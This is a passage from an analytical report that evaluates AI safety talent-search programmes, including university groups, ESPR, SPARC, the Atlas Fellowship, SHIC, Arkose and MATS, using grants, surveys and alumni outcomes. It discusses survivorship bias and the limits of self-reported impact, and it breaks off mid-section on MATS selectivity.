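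The figures for MIT are weak evidence that a university's students matter more than its group. MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates and Oxford about 12,000, yet 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT and 8% at Oxford. An MIT undergraduate was therefore more than twice as likely as an Oxford one to be a respondent. But MIT's group can have received only a small part of the credit, since groups at four other universities took the vast majority of the points for groups at top-15 universities. Rose concludes that a stronger group at MIT might achieve a lot. An equally reasonable conclusion is that many MIT students enter the field without one, although some may have gone to Harvard's groups nearby.

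Factors other than talent may also explain the concentration. The advisers may have known more people from Oxford and Stanford. The four leading groups were older than many of their rivals, some of which started in 2016 or later. Funding also later went to groups at prestigious universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups, had singled out 17 university groups for extra help. CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year* records that 13 of them had a funded organiser in 2021–22, up from six the year before.

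A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. People who start a club on catastrophic risk are presumably already interested in the subject, though some of these respondents said running the group had drawn them in further.

### Mentions per participant

In the 2023 survey, university groups received 82 mentions and ESPR received 7. Comparing how much each did per person also requires knowing how many people each reached. The funder did not publish participant numbers alongside the mentions, but rough estimates are possible.

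ESPR's *FAQ* lists the 2026 camp as the ninth and gives the usual intake as about 30 students. If the camp ran every year from 2023, there had been five camps by the end of 2022. If it ran every year from the first camp in 2016, there had been seven. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality*, an early grant page, gives a larger intake of about 40. These figures would put the total intake by the end of 2022 between 150 people (five camps of 30) and 280 (seven camps of 40).

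Participation in university groups is harder to measure, because it is unclear who counts as a participant. CEA's *Growth and engagement in EA groups* reports a census of 309 active groups in December 2022, of which 150 were at universities. Across all 309, organisers estimated that 26,091 people had come to at least one event in the past year. Of these groups, 114 ran introductory programmes, which an average of 26 people per group finished. Organisers also counted 2,078 "engaged" members, who had spent at least 100 hours on the ideas and taken a serious step because of them.

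University groups made up about half of all groups, so the estimates below assign them half of the attendees and half of the engaged members. They made up 72% of the groups with introductory programmes, so the estimates assign them 72% of the people who finished one. The low end of each range covers 2022 alone. The high end is three times that, to allow for people who came in earlier years, when there were fewer groups.

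| Programme | Who counts as a participant | Estimated participants | Mentions | Mentions per 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPR | Everyone who attended a camp | 150–280 | 7 | 25–47 |
| University groups | Anyone who came to an event | 13,000–39,000 | 82 | 2–6 |
| University groups | People who finished an introductory programme | 2,100–6,300 | 82 | 13–39 |
| University groups | Engaged members | 1,000–3,000 | 82 | 27–82 |

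University groups are probably ahead of ESPR if only engaged members count, but ESPR leads by at least four to one if everyone who came to an event is included.

Both comparisons are unfair. Someone who came to one talk received far less than someone who spent ten days at a residential camp. Counting only engaged members is unfair in the other direction. Applying for a relevant job was one of the steps that qualified a person as engaged, so the count consists largely of people with whom the group had already succeeded.

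The best comparison is with people who took an introductory programme, and for them the groups' range overlaps with ESPR's. But ESPR's figure includes everyone who attended, so the groups' range needs to be corrected for people who dropped out. CEA reported that about 30% of participants dropped out of its online courses. If the groups lost people at the same rate, their range falls to roughly 9 to 27 mentions per 1,000 participants, almost entirely below ESPR's.

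That is a much better result for ESPR than 7 mentions against 82, but it is uncertain, because with so few mentions, chance could easily have produced 3 or 14 instead of 7. ESPR's eventual rate could also be higher. It takes students aged 16 to 19, and many of those who had attended by 2022 were too young to have a career that the survey could pick up. Even now, most alumni of the camps its organisers run are at university or younger.

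A higher rate would not prove that ESPR does more for each student, because the difference could be a selection effect. A camp twelve times the size also might not get twelve times the mentions, because its organisers would have to accept applicants further down their list. A funder with a fixed number of places should care about the rate per participant, but one trying to fill a large field also has to care about the total.

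### People missing from the results

Rose describes the 2020 data as "primarily data about success stories". Like the career stories, the surveys left out almost everyone who took part in a programme and then lost interest.

This survivorship problem could change how programmes rank as well as inflate every score. Suppose two programmes each bring ten people into the field, but the second also puts off ten others who would have joined. The two would score equally in a survey of people who joined, even though the second had added no one to the field on net.

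Respondents reported some harm, but it made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. They were more often negative about organisations and writing linked to the rationalist community, even though some of these also ranked among the most helpful. Those complaints came from people who stayed despite what they disliked. It is unknown whether the same things drove many others away, because people who left altogether would not have been invited to respond.

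New programmes are underrepresented for a different reason. In 2023 MATS and the online AI safety course were both about two years old, and Bergal says that the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Respondents to the 2020 survey had typically come to an adviser's attention two to four years after first hearing of the ideas. At that pace, advisers would not yet have noticed most of the people MATS had helped by 2023. Its six mentions are therefore not evidence that it does less than university groups, which started several years earlier.

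### Respondents as judges of their own careers

Both surveys depend on people knowing what changed their lives, and the 2020 results give some reason to doubt that they do. Open Philanthropy itself came 13th or 15th among the 34 influences, depending on the measure, when respondents wrote freely, but first or second when they saw its name on a list. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey and could see who gave each answer, and many worked in areas it funded. Rose advises readers to more or less ignore that ranking.

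Local groups, by contrast, came first or tied for first in the free-text answers, but fourth or seventh when respondents worked from the list. Rose suspects that a prompt leads some people to answer whether they *like* an organisation instead of whether it helped them. It may also remind them of help they had forgotten. Bergal's 2023 figures come from unprompted answers, which should reduce the bias towards well-liked organisations but may favour influences that are easy to remember, and a close group of university friends is probably easier to remember than a web page.

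Rose also examined 50 of the 2020 respondents individually. About ten had named one organisation, work or group among the most important factors in their lives, but then did not select it from the list and chose a different one instead. Respondents who give inconsistent answers within three hours are unlikely to be reliable about what they would have done without a reading group five years earlier. None of the four measures is reduced to account for influences that something else could have replaced.

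The answers about age are directly relevant to whether to look for people at school, but they need the same caution. The median respondent had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and only 27% had heard of them by 18. Respondents typically said the best age to hear of them would have been 16, often because they would have chosen a different subject at university. Only five wished they had heard later.

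Open Philanthropy took this as meaningful evidence in favour of reaching people at school, but acknowledged that respondents might want to look like lifelong believers, or might remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were. The answers suggest that an earlier start would have suited many respondents. But because these are people who eventually accepted the ideas, their answers can't show how many sixteen-year-olds would have listened, or whether anyone could have identified these respondents at that age.

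## Searches for proven talent among school students, mathematicians and ML researchers

Respondents to the 2020 survey typically wished they had heard of effective altruism at 16. SPARC in the United States has looked for exceptional students of about that age since 2012, and its European counterpart ESPR has done so since 2016. In a short set of slides titled *SPARC*, Christiano (2017) wrote that the camp's organisers could identify school students with "a significant probability of becoming top researchers". He also hoped the camp would make those students more thoughtful, and the technology they built more beneficial as a result.

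Anyone could test the first claim by following the students for ten or fifteen years. The second is harder to test because that also requires knowing what happened to similar students who never attended.

### How the camps choose students and what they teach

SPARC relies heavily on competition results to select students. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant page *Center for Applied Rationality*, named after the charity that then housed SPARC, describes many of the students as among the top US scorers in national or international mathematics contests. Yan Zhang, SPARC's director, told the Future of Life Institute that most had won olympiads in mathematics or computing. Medals are now less common among students, or at least the organisers emphasise them less. In its appeal for the 2026 camp, SPARC counted three former competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad among about 30 students.

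A medal alone has never been enough to get into SPARC, and some students get in without one. According to Borderless' *Aperçu de SPARC Summer Program*, a listing of the 2025 entry rules, applicants answered the camp's written questions and sometimes had a short interview, but did not have to send grades, test scores or references. Zhang also experimented with admitting excellent writers and original thinkers, and thought they consistently did well. Admission therefore depends on the organisers' judgement. This may well be sensible, but it leaves outsiders with no clear cutoff and no list of applicants who fell just below it.

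Christiano's slides describe a 12-day camp with 30 hours of classes on mathematics, computer science, decision-making and "the world outside". Across the 2016 and 2017 camps, instructors gave more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and risks to human survival. Zhang said they did not push students towards AI. However, one former student wrote in *SPARC applications are now live* that the camp was originally meant to get mathematics students interested in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that its focus had since widened. Evan Chen, who attended in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor, also warned in a 2018 note in *Things SPARC* that the camp had changed direction substantially since 2015. The former students whose careers are long enough to assess therefore attended a rather different camp from today's.

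ESPR is a ten-day camp for students aged 16 to 19, with sessions on subjects such as information theory, game theory, judgement under uncertainty and AI. FABRIC, the Czech nonprofit that runs ESPR, also runs PAIR, a camp that focuses more on AI and accepts people up to 21 (FABRIC, *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*). FABRIC has close ties to AI safety research. Jan Kulveit, ESPR's executive director, leads an alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, and ESPR lists Neel Nanda among its instructors.

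### What the funder paid and what it asked

Open Philanthropy was the main philanthropic funder of both camps for several years. It also funded the Atlas Fellowship, a larger programme for school students that began in 2022. The grants on record total $16.7 million.

| Programme | Open Philanthropy's grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $304,000; $560,000; $700,000; $180,000 | $1.74 million |
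| ESPR, including its pilot and a later grant to FABRIC | $120,000; $340,000; $510,000; $4,715,000; $500,000 | $6.19 million |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5,000,000; $1,800,000; $2,000,000 | $8.80 million |

ESPR began with an eight-day pilot, for which Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000 (*Center for Applied Rationality General Support*). In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $340,000 in the hope that the camp would orient students towards problems it considered important. The largest grant, of $4,715,000, also covered a residency in London for alumni, according to Open Philanthropy. The most recent grant on record is for $500,000 (Open Philanthropy, *FABRIC Rationality Camp Programs*).

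Open Philanthropy has published its reasons for the first SPARC grant. It thought highly of several instructors, had heard good things from people who knew the camp, and could see that the students were unusually talented. It admitted that the camp's impact was hard to assess, because SPARC was young and its students were still at school. Much of the money was for a logistics manager, who would free Christiano, Steinhardt and other volunteers for their own work.

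Open Philanthropy then listed five follow-up questions, four about the logistics manager and one about corporate fundraising. None was about what the students went on to do. That was understandable in 2016, when few of them could have finished a degree. But a student who was 17 at the first camp is now about 31, so someone could now collect this information.

In August 2024 SPARC received a final $180,000, which Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) calls an "exit grant". Good Ventures, a foundation that gives through Open Philanthropy, announced that it was leaving several small areas and said the decision did not reflect the value of its grantees' work. If SPARC fell within one of those areas, the exit is weak evidence about the camp's results.

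For 2026, SPARC had $120,000 from quantitative trading firms and was looking for other donors to avoid depending on them alone. The firms presumably hope to hire some of the camp's students, so they may be competing with AI safety for the same people, as Jane Street did for Nanda. ESPR's organisers now have a grant from Carina Initiatives.

### What is known about the alumni

Nanda is the only former student of either camp whom public accounts clearly identify as a leading AI safety researcher. He first went to ESPR at 17 and thinks it significantly increased the good he can expect to do, though he has also credited several later steps. SPARC says on its website that its alumni have become "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies", but gives no numbers. In 2018, Zhang's examples of early impact were a spreadsheet company for finance and a shared house for programmers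 in Silicon Valley.

Neither SPARC nor ESPR appears to have published a systematic follow-up of its alumni, though both groups are small enough to make one feasible. At 30 students a year, SPARC has taught roughly 450 people, and ESPR puts the alumni community of all FABRIC's camps at almost 400. Clay's study of fellowships used LinkedIn profiles to cover 647 people, more than either group.

Without such a list, people have judged from the people they know and reached different conclusions. In replies to a 2020 essay on school outreach, the researcher Ryan Carey said he could not think of anyone from the UK or EU who had attended SPARC, its European version or a third school programme and was now working full time on effective altruism. He suggested that fewer than 1% of participants did so. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that at least a couple of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute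 had attended one of these programmes.

One or two people can change the percentage a lot here. If the European camp ran every year from 2016 to 2019 with 30 to 40 students, it had 120 to 160 alumni, and two of them at one institute would already make up 1.3% to 1.7% of the total. Even this is uncertain, because Cotton-Barratt did not say which programme the two had attended.

Another commenter, who had looked at the output of similar programmes, was excited about the career paths of about a third of participants, but admitted having had a reason to be optimistic. The commenter also argued that the conversion rate was the wrong measure because a few outliers usually account for most of a programme's impact. That is fair, but it makes the missing list more important. With only a few dozen students a year, one remarkable career could justify a camp's whole budget, so wrongly crediting the camp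 for that career could make a useless programme look excellent.

Kulveit replied that most European alumni were probably still studying, and that ESPR was not trying to maximise conversions to effective altruism. The organisers' aims therefore differed somewhat from the funder's hopes, and a camp can meet its own aims while producing few safety researchers.

### The Atlas Fellowship

Atlas attempted something similar on a larger scale. At its launch, the Atlas Fellowship (2022) offered about 100 school students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. According to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, it had received $5 million from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, in addition to its first $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

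Applicants in 2023 went through a short form, a written stage of two to five hours, and interviews. The organisers looked for intellectual ability, initiative, curiosity and willingness to change one's mind. They counted Olympiad medals and very high test scores as evidence of ability, but told students who had neither to try the problems in the application. The scholarship had fallen to $10,000 by that year.

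In its appeal for a second intake, the Atlas Fellowship reported that its first year had 111 participants, who rated the programme 9 out of 10 both at the end and several months later, with response rates above 80%. The typical fellow said they now used techniques for clearer thinking about once a week, up from once a month. The organisers had the impression that the programme had been fairly transformative for about 30% of fellows.

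The Atlas Fellowship closed its programme in November 2023. Co-founder Jonas Vollmer gave three reasons in a letter, *November 2023 Update* (2023). Funders were unlikely to pay for the hundreds of students a year he had hoped to reach. He and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety directly. The programme had also succeeded "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". Vollmer mentioned a thorough evaluation of the programme's effects but gave none of its figures.

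The high ratings are consistent with the closure. Teenagers can love eleven days in Berkeley without changing what they do afterwards, and the organisers had said they were not aiming to change career plans. If Atlas filled all 100 places in 2023 and spent every grant, it cost about $65,000 per fellow, compared with $3,300 to $5,000 per student at SPARC. The true figure may be lower, since Atlas closed and may not have spent all the money. Still, "less than hoped" is a serious result for such an expensive programme. It is also a more candid self-assessment than most programmes give.

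### Why SHIC failed

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) tried a broad approach to the same age group. Its staff visited schools, mostly around Vancouver, and taught whole classes about comparing charities and choosing which problems to work on. *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* (Bullock and Low, 2019) describes 106 workshops in 2018 for 2,580 participants at 40 institutions. Just over half the participants had one session of about 80 minutes, and the rest usually had three sessions.

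Teachers liked the workshops, and a quarter of the schools that SHIC contacted booked at least one. Surveys before and after found small improvements in students' knowledge and attitudes, although students may have given the answers they thought the instructors wanted. SHIC did badly at its most important goal, which was to get promising students to continue. Staff sent 508 invitations to advanced workshops. Seventeen students expressed interest, five came to the first workshop and two of those five came to the second. SHIC also emailed a three-month survey to 388 students, and 37 started it.

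Some of the low turnout was due to bad luck or logistics. The second workshop fell on a cold, wet Sunday morning just before the holidays, some students lived far away, and teenagers don't read much email. But only about 1% of invited students came even to the first workshop, and these problems probably don't fully explain that.

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) disagreed with the many people in effective altruism who took SHIC's experience as a sign that school students were the wrong audience. He argued that SHIC's workshops were short and did little to select their audience, and that a few hours of talks to a few hundred random university students would have been just as disappointing. Successful university groups meet for weeks or months and draw on people whom admissions offices have already selected. The only school programmes he knew of that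 were at all comparable were SPARC and ESPR, and he knew a decent number of their alumni who had gone on to promising work.

This is a good argument against blaming SHIC's failure on age, but a much weaker argument that selection made the difference, because the camps also differed from SHIC in almost every other way.

| | SHIC in 2018 | SPARC and ESPR |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Whole school classes | Applicants with evidence of unusual ability |
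| Who chose | Teachers booked the session | Students applied |
| Time | 80 minutes, or about three sessions | 10 to 12 days |
| Setting | Classroom | Residential camp |
| Main subject | Charities, causes and careers | Mathematics, reasoning and some AI |
| Result observed | Attendance at a further workshop | Scattered reports about careers |

SHIC was short and unselective, while the camps are long and selective, so comparing them cannot show whether length or selection makes the difference. If only length matters, a ten-day camp would also work on ordinary students, and a funder could drop the olympiad filter and admit far more people. If only selection matters, 80 minutes with olympiad medallists might be enough, at a tiny fraction of the cost. To find out, a funder would need to try both a short workshop for exceptional students and a long camp for ordinary students who want to come.

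Comparing turnout at the advanced workshops between SHIC students who took one session and those who took three could have given a hint about the effect of programme length, though five attendees would not have settled much. The last row of the table is also a problem, because the camps were never given the test that SHIC failed.

Low, who had helped run SHIC, reached a similar view to Shlegeris's. She told a reader in 2021 that school outreach might work with highly promising students, a longer programme and a strong brand, such as a link to an elite university. The reader had disputed that SHIC failed, because staff had only been unable to find evidence of lasting effects. This objection is somewhat convincing for effects on later careers, which SHIC could not have measured for about five years, but less so for students' willingness to come back, which SHIC measured directly.

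Shlegeris's argument influenced Open Philanthropy's funding, or at least matched its thinking. Claire Zabel, who had investigated an earlier Open Philanthropy grant to ESPR, supplied several of the points in his essay. The following year, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Zabel, 2021) cited the essay and discounted the less targeted school projects as weak evidence. It invited proposals for programmes for gifted people aged 15 to 25 that might reach hundreds or even tens of thousands a year. Atlas received its first grant in March 2022. Its disappointing results count somewhat against the argument, because Atlas was selective, residential and eleven days long.

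### The years between school and research

Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about SHIC, pointed out in reply to Shlegeris that someone recruited at school has four years of university in which to lose interest before doing any useful work. Hurford also warned that good students tend to want authority figures to like them. They may sound enthusiastic about ideas they don't hold very strongly, which would make a programme look more successful than it was.

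Shlegeris accounted for the delay before school recruits start work, but not for the chance that they drift away from the field at university. He assumed that work loses 10% of its value with each year of delay. A recruit who is four years younger is then worth about 66% as much (0.9⁴), so recruiting at school breaks even if it is about a third cheaper, which Shlegeris thought plausible. If half of the school recruits also drift away, and university recruits have no comparable loss, the value falls to 33% and recruiting at school has to be two thirds cheaper to break even. The one-half is hypothetical, and no one has measured the real rate for these camps.

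Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours worried instead that there is not much to tell a 16-year-old, because sensible advice, such as studying a quantitative subject at a good university, is already common. University students are about to choose a job or a city, so advice can change what they do next week. Todd preferred to fund outreach at top universities, where it had a track record, but said that data from SPARC could change his mind.

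The available data on age don't come from the camps. Shlegeris asked a small workshop of people new to long-term causes whether they had heard of effective altruism before 18, and remembered about two thirds raising their hands. Todd replied that the median age among the most engaged respondents to a large survey of the movement was 22. David Moss, who had analysed the survey, found that engagement peaked among people who got involved at 20. People who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23, and the few who started at 15 or 16 were somewhat less engaged. These figures don't support the idea that younger is better, but they also don't show that 17 is too young, and the survey missed people who heard the ideas at 16 and had forgotten them by 20.

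Finding talent is also harder among school students than among university students. Shlegeris acknowledged that talented people are less concentrated in particular schools than in particular universities, and Hurford thought altruism and ambition were easier to judge in university students. Olympiads partly solve the concentration problem because they select talented students whom a camp can then recruit, much as university admissions do for a university group. Their results are useful for identifying 17-year-olds who are good at hard mathematics problems, but much less useful for predicting who will want to work on AI safety at 25.

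### Risks to students

Shlegeris mentioned the risk of abuse at residential programmes in a single line. Matthew van der Merwe replied that it deserved far more attention, because ESPR had already failed to protect its students properly. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped run the camp at the time, had let a man assist there who was later credibly accused of serious abuse. He invited a student who was a minor to leave early and go with him to the Burning Man festival, and persuaded a member of staff to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff intervened, and by then the student had decided not to go. The Center called its decision to let the man assist particularly unwise, and said it did not believe that any students had been harmed.

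Van der Merwe called this a terrible track record and thought it a strong reason to stop unless organisers could show they had learned from it. ESPR became independent of the Center in 2019. It now says it trains its staff and has a team member meet every minor at the airport, but those measures would not necessarily stop a trusted adult from behaving badly.

Some of the things that may make a camp effective also make it dangerous. Students spend ten days away from their families, with adults they admire, discussing ideas that could change their plans. SHIC's classroom visits carried much less of this risk and probably had much less influence. Nanda had a good experience himself, but he felt uneasy about outreach to minors and knew people whose time at ESPR had been pretty negative. He said this had more to do with the rationality content than with effective altruism.

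### Adults with proven ability

Searching among adults involves much less waiting than searching among school students, and it avoids the problems of looking after minors. A mathematician or a published machine learning researcher has already shown ability, so the main uncertainty is whether they will take an interest in AI safety.

MIRI looked for proven talent through workshops and summer fellowships. One fellowship ran for almost three weeks in July 2015, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* describes it as "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". The same timeline lists a grant of $111,757 for a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students", though it is unclear whether this was the same event. That would be about $2,500 per student, so even a few good hires would have made it cheap. The number of hires matters most, but the description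 "relatively successful" doesn't give it.

Individual cases add a little evidence. Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth both came through MIRI's programmes, though both were already interested. Bergal and Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy's survey suggested another series, the AIRCS workshops for computer scientists, had affected some careers. People with proven ability can also do harm quickly, as in the case of the former MIRI recruiter whose participant went on to improve OpenAI's models.

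Open Philanthropy ran its own search among doctoral students in machine learning. Its AI Fellowship, which began in 2018, paid stipends and tuition to students with excellent academic records and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. The first class had seven fellows. The 2020 class had ten, including Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez, both among the twenty influential researchers discussed earlier.

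Two out of ten would be a very high success rate, but this class was chosen because it includes two famous names. The result is better evidence that the selectors could recognise promise than that the money made a difference, since Hendrycks and Perez were already doing research at Berkeley and New York University, where doctoral students usually have funding. By that stage, selectors can read an applicant's papers, which makes promise much easier to judge than an olympiad score does.

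Arkose approached people who were already established. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals to help them move into safety research. It found 179 of them by emailing researchers with papers at three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), after filtering for those most likely to benefit.

Arkose reported that 78% of those who gave feedback said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so this was about 126 people, or 41% of everyone called. The share among everyone called could be as high as 89% if all the non-respondents would have agreed. Respondents answered immediately after the call, when they could report an intention but had not yet had time to act on it. A reader asked whether Arkose had tracked later career changes or published research, which would be far better evidence.

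Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and received little or no feedback. Its staff guessed that funders might fear a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off AI safety.

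## Selective research fellowships: the record of MATS and similar programmes

Arkose tried to get established researchers interested in AI safety, while MATS mostly takes people who are already interested and gives them a few months of research under an experienced mentor. MATS has published far more about its alumni than SPARC, ESPR or the Atlas Fellowship, so it offers the best available evidence on what happens to the people a talent search selects.

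### From a student project to 2,200 applicants

MATS began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford staff and students working on global catastrophic risks. According to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, SERI launched in May 2020. Its two professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, taught the course "Preventing Human Extinction". Open Philanthropy gave them $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, careers support and a speaker series.

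The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) web page that includes *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* lists undergraduate research fellowships in 2020 and 2021, a study of cascading risks, videos of imagined extinctions in 2075, and conferences that continued into 2026. SERI also sponsored a student AI safety club, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). SERI does not appear to have published what its undergraduate researchers did next, so MATS seems to be the only part of its work with results that outsiders can examine.

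MATS started in late 2021 as a six-week trial with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative found participants by asking the discussion leaders on the Cambridge AI safety course to recommend promising people. According to the initiative's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, each participant finished the trial by explaining and extending an existing piece of research. Hubinger judged the results to decide who could go on to do new research.

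MATS began as a talent search inside a broad programme. Ryan Kidd, who was in the first group and now helps run MATS, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that all five members of that group came from the Cambridge course. If they took it in summer 2021, when EA Cambridge accepted 168 people, MATS chose about 3% of the intake. The course had already gathered interested people, and its discussion leaders had watched them for weeks.

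The trial's organisers, Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, had run hackathons and summer research programmes for SERI, according to ARM Fund, which helped pay for the second round. Zhang soon left to co-found the Center for AI Safety with Dan Hendrycks. Kidd had advised the organisers on the first round, and they asked Kidd to help run the second.

Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first round of MATS, about an eighth of its grant to SERI for student education. It gave roughly $1 million for the second round (Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*) and doubled that for the third.

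| Programme | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 | 5 | By recommendation |
| Summer 2022 | About 30 | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | About 120 (from 126 offers) | 5.7% |

The acceptance rates for 2022 and 2025 come from Kidd's replies to comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, and the 2025 intake from MATS (2025). A 33% acceptance rate for 30 places implies about 90 applicants in summer 2022. By summer 2026, applications had therefore grown more than twentyfold, while places had grown fourfold. Much of the growth in applications came after the winter 2024–25 cohort, for which MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 878 applicants.

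For autumn 2026, MATS offered a ten-week programme with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The monthly computing budget was nearly double that of the summer programme. MATS also moved to three programmes a year and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found or build up organisations.

### What alumni reported in 2024

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS was smaller and easier to get into when they attended, so their answers are a poor guide to today's fellows.

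Of the 72, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% in total were working on alignment. The distinction matters because anyone with savings or a grant can do independent research without an employer deciding that their work is worth paying for.

Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. MATS originally published a figure of 7%, then removed people who fell outside the survey's period. Two of the three alumni it named in this category worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In a reply to a reader, MATS said alumni on AI companies' safety teams had generally described their work as alignment.

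Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS also reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Since only 68% had published anything, this presumably means 78% of those who had. The figure also combines two very different answers, because someone who answered "possibly" may think the publication would most likely have happened anyway.

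MATS sped up publication by more than six months for 10% of alumni, and by one to six months for another 14%. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better.

Fellows valued their peers more than any other part of the programme. When MATS asked about each part, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part or a significant part of the programme's value, compared with 72% for mentorship. This supports careful selection, because the quality of a fellow's peers depends on whom MATS admits. It also suggests that a much larger MATS might help each fellow less.

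Another 30% of alumni said they would have attended without any stipend. Money evidently wasn't what attracted them, but their answers can't show how many other people a lower stipend would have deterred, because those people never became alumni. When MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, the savings paid for about 18 more places.

A few respondents thought MATS had harmed them. One said the experience made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement. Another went into technical research because of MATS but wasn't sure this was a good thing.

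### The alumni who did not reply

More than half of the alumni did not answer the 2024 survey. If the 72 respondents were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 alumni and about 85 did not reply. About 56 respondents (78%) were working on alignment. The share of all alumni working on alignment depends on what the non-respondents were doing.

| Assumption about the 85 who did not reply | Alumni in the field | Share of all 157 |
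|---|---|---|
| None were in the field | 56 | 36% |
| They were half as likely as respondents to be in the field | 89 | 57% |
| They were as likely as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All were in the field | 141 | 90% |

Both extremes are implausible, but the answers alone cannot narrow the range. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, which would put the true figure below 78%. But some people with demanding safety jobs may have been too busy to reply.

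Later figures suggest the bias was modest. MATS told a reader in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, because this was usually public. It now says that 80% of pre-2025 alumni work directly in AI safety. If that was also true of the 157, about 70 of the 85 people who didn't reply (82%) were in the field, a similar share to those who did reply. The two figures cover different groups and dates, so this is only a rough check.

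Chris Clay also arrived at around 80%, in preliminary results for *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which covers nine fellowships. Clay produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and subjective judgement of who counted as working in AI safety. Both counts may be too high, because people who stay in the field are easier to trace and have more reason to mention the fellowship on a public profile.

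### The 2025 survey, programme by programme

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. If it contacted nearly all of the roughly 446 people it had trained by then, about 28% replied, a lower rate than in 2024.

The results appeared in May 2026 in a set of 31 analyses of how MATS selects fellows (MATS 2026). The analyses use MATS's internal data but have no named author. One of the notes on data problems ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests an AI agent wrote at least part of the text.

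The written conclusions also disagree with the tables in two places. In the text, 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but in the tables 83% to 100% of every group do. In the text, connections and a stronger CV rank above skills as the main benefits of MATS, but skills rank first in the table. The figures below come from the tables.

They cover the 106 respondents who attended from summer 2023 onwards. MATS lists some programmes in two parts, apparently the main programme and its extension, which the table combines.

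| Programme | Respondents | Published since MATS | Paper at a top conference | Received funding since MATS | At an AI safety organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 100% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% | 65% | 100% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% | 30% | 93% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% | 21% | 97% |
| All | 106 | 64% | 33% | 46% | 95% |

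Fewer of the recent fellows had published, but this is weak evidence about their quality. The summer 2025 programme held its closing event on 22 August, in the middle of the survey period, so its fellows had almost no time to publish. The analysis also counted missing answers as "no", which may have lowered the figures for publications and funding.

The 95% figure for fellows at AI safety organisations calls for more caution. According to the analysis, people who were doing well were more likely to reply, so the results are best treated as an upper bound. Many recent fellows may also still have been in the funded extension when they answered.

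An earlier MATS follow-up, covering fellows who had stayed for the spring 2024 extension, found less favourable results. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety. The published percentages fit a group of 18 people, which would mean that six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates, three had no job and only one worked at a technical safety organisation. Most had hoped to join one of the leading AI companies, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so.

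In the 2025 survey, nine of the ten respondents from that winter's programme were at an AI safety organisation. Some of the 18 probably found jobs in the year between, and those who didn't may have been less likely to respond.

The 2025 tables also have a column for leading AI companies, which is best ignored. It lists 86 of the 106 respondents, and 101 are listed at an AI safety organisation, so at least 81 must be in both columns. Some overlap would make sense if safety teams at AI companies count as safety organisations, but this much suggests a mistake in classifying employers.

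Respondents' explanations of how MATS had helped are more useful. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. A fellow who becomes a better researcher adds something to the field, whereas a stronger CV or a reference may only help the fellow get a job ahead of someone equally good. It can also help an employer recognise ability it would otherwise have missed. Alumni seem to have received plenty of both kinds of help.

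### Selectivity and the quality of fellows

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% to around 5%. If a narrower search finds better people, its fellows should have improved as the rate fell, but insiders disagree about whether they did.

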